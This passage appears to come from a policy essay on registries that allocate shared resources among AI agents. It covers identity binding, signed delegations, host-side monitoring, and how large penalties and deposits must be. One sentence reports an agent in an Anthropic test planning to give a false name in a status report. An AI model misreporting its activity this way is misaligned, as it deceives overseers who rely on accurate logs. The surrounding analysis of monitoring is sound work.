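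To count principals, the registry has to know which agents belong to the same one. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent's identity to a person or company that has passed an identity check, using cryptography to keep the details of the check private. But De Frutos mentions that a bank could split its claim among its subsidiaries, so a registry would also have to treat companies under common control as one principal. It would probably still miss some arrangements, such as someone paying a friend to register separately.

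Limits per principal needn't be equal. A hospital may reasonably get more than a hobbyist because it pays more or has shown a greater need. But a principal's share shouldn't grow with the number of agents it runs.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an attacker can also compromise other people's agents and act through them, so that each false claim comes from an agent with a genuine identity and an innocent owner. Owners might also falsely blame an attacker for what their own agents did. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists owners who deny responsibility for their agents as a threat.

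A signed delegation would help with all of these. Before an agent made its first claim, its principal would sign a short statement of which resources the agent may request, how much it may spend and when its authority ends. The registry would refuse any claim outside those terms, which would limit what a hijacker could do. The signature would make it hard for the principal to disown claims within the terms. If the agent started helpers, their claims would count against the same delegation.

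### Checking the claim itself

A principal with a verified name can still lie about what it needs. Registries for radios and drones have several ways to test a claim or limit the damage from a false one.

Higher-power radios in the 3.5 GHz band need a certified installer, who signs for the location and antenna details. This works because a false entry carries the name of an installer whose livelihood depends on the certificate. The white-space databases, by contrast, accepted contact names like "John Doe". The nearest counterpart for an AI agent is the cloud company that runs it, which could sign a statement of which model is running and on which machine. Secure hardware can do part of this automatically. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes chips that certify that a given program produced a given output from a given input, so a principal couldn't secretly substitute a different program.

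The FAA requires most drones to broadcast their identity, position and altitude during flight, along with the location of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can compare the flight with the plan, and the police can find the pilot. But the drone reports its own position, so a dishonest operator could broadcast a false one. Detecting this requires an independent measurement, such as radar.

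An agent's activity log, like the drone's broadcast, is only as reliable as the software that produces it. One of the agents in Anthropic's test planned to have its program give a false name in a status report. The computer that hosts the shared resource can check more reliably because it measures directly how much processor time an agent uses and which files it changes. In this respect AI agents are easier to monitor than drones, as long as all their work passes through the host.

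| Method | Use today | Counterpart for AI agents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified installer | Signs for a radio's location | Cloud company signs for the model and machine | Whether the job is worth doing |
| Sensor | Detects naval radar | Host measures processor time and file changes | Whether the activity is useful |
| Position broadcast | Shows where a drone is | Activity log, compared with the host's own records | Anything done on other machines |
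| Expiring lease | Silences a radio that loses contact | The same, with a limit on renewals | Whether the holder needed the lease |
| Deposit | Discourages defaults by bidders in spectrum auctions | Money held until the registry has checked the claim | Any lie that nobody can detect |
| Access gate | Keeps out of a building anyone without a pass | A program that refuses actions without a grant | Claims that are larger than necessary |

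Gates and leases make some lies less useful, though they don't establish whether a claim is true. If an agent understates its needs to get in sooner, the gate blocks it when it tries to use more than its grant. The gate doesn't stop an agent that overstates its needs, but a short lease limits how long it can hold the surplus, and the host's measurements show how much it left unused.

### Claims that nobody can observe

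A registry can use measurements to check claims about the present, such as which model an agent uses or whether a machine is free. Forecasts have to be checked later. If an agent says a job will take three hours, the registry can compare this with the actual time once the job ends. One wrong forecast means little, but a principal whose jobs regularly finish in a third of the time it reserved is either careless or padding its claims. The registry could shorten that principal's next grants to match its record.

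Urgency is different because the host can't measure, either at the time or afterwards, how much a two-hour delay would harm the principal. Cryptography doesn't help, because it can prove where a statement came from but not whether it is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a secure system that can guarantee a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining.

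A registry can use this limited guarantee when the source is trustworthy. If a clinic's agent asks for priority, the registry could require a signed label from the clinic's booking system that names the nurse who judged the case urgent. Like the radio installer, the nurse is a professional who could lose a licence for signing something false. Few of the tasks agents perform have such a professional to vouch for them.

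When the registry can't verify that a job is urgent, it can limit how many urgent claims each principal makes. It might allow five a month and accept them without question. A principal without real emergencies will probably use its five on ordinary jobs, but it can't call everything urgent. Charging for priority works similarly and adapts better to principals with different needs. Both methods fail if a principal can register twice.

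### How large must a penalty be?

For claims that it can check, a registry doesn't need to check every one. It can audit a sample and punish the lies it finds. Suppose a lie gains the liar g, the registry catches it with probability p, and a liar who gets caught pays a penalty F but keeps the gain. On average the liar ends up with g − pF. Lying doesn't pay if

pF ≥ g, or F ≥ g/p.

If an agent gains 100 from a lie and the registry catches 5% of lies, the penalty must be at least 2,000 to cancel the expected gain. If the registry can also take back the gain from the lies it catches, the minimum penalty falls to 1,900.

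The probability p of catching a lie is the fraction of claims the registry audits times the fraction of lies an audit detects. If the registry audits a tenth of claims and audits detect half of lies, p is 5%. For a claim about urgency, p is close to zero, so no realistic penalty would be large enough to deter lying.

Real penalties often fall short of this standard. Pennsylvania's fines for breaking excavation rules averaged about $758 per violation in 2025. If one in ten unreported digs led to such a fine, which is only a guess, the fines would deter only contractors who saved less than about $76 by not calling before they dug, and a day's delay for a crew costs far more than that.

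The registry also has to estimate g, which may be hard to judge from the liar's own use of the resource. Seuken and colleagues warn that a drone operator might fly costly detours just to fill the airspace and keep a competitor out. The operator gains from the harm to its rival, and the value of its own flights doesn't include that gain.

Raising the penalty further also hurts honest participants, because audits make mistakes. If the registry wrongly punishes honest claims with probability q, honesty is at least as profitable as lying only if (p − q)F ≥ g. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the penalty in the example rises from 2,000 to 2,500, and each honest claim carries an expected loss of 25. Participants whose claims are worth less than that would do better not to participate. Agents often make innocent errors about how long a job will take, so a registry should reserve large penalties for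 lies it can clearly prove, such as a forged signature, and respond to bad forecasts with smaller grants.

### When there is nobody to punish

The calculation assumes that the liar can pay, so it should use the amount the registry can collect rather than the penalty set in its rules. An agent has only the money its principal gives it, and the registry can't collect from a principal it can't find. Even a known principal may be unable to pay. Seuken and colleagues point out that a serious accident might bankrupt a small drone company and leave others to bear the cost, so the company has too little reason to be careful.

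Expelling the liar is a weak substitute. It hurts a principal that has built up a good record and wants to keep it, but if a new identity costs $0.30, everyone else loses only about $0.30. The registry could treat newcomers worse until they had proved themselves, which would make starting over less attractive, but it would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

A deposit avoids the problem of collection, because the registry already has the money. In the example, each claim would need a deposit of 2,000, which the registry would return once the time for an audit had passed. Locking up 2,000 for an hour costs about one cent in interest at 5% a year, but the claimant must have the 2,000 in the first place. Everyone that Seuken and colleagues interviewed about drone traffic wanted a low barrier to entry, and large deposits would raise it.

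With a smaller deposit, the registry has to catch a larger share of false claims. A deposit of 500 deters a gain of 100 only if p is at least 20%, so the registry would need four times as many audits. Deposits also have to grow with the number of claims they cover. Suppose a principal deposits 2,000 once and makes 50 false claims worth 100 each, with a 5% chance of detection on each. It has a 92% chance of getting caught at least once, so it expects to lose about 1,850, but it gains 5,000 from the claims.

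A small principal could instead find a guarantor, such as an insurer or the cloud company that runs its agent. The guarantor would pay if the agent lied and the principal couldn't or wouldn't pay, so it would have a reason to check who its customers are and drop dishonest ones. This could work well for the many agents that run on a few large companies' machines, but those companies would gain some control over who may use the registry.

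If an agent has no deposit, no guarantor and no traceable principal, the registry can change only g. It can refuse the agent or restrict it to grants that are hardly worth lying for, such as a few minutes, revocable at any time, on a machine nobody else has requested. Such agents would also have to share one small quota, because the registry couldn't tell whether a thousand of them had a thousand owners or one.
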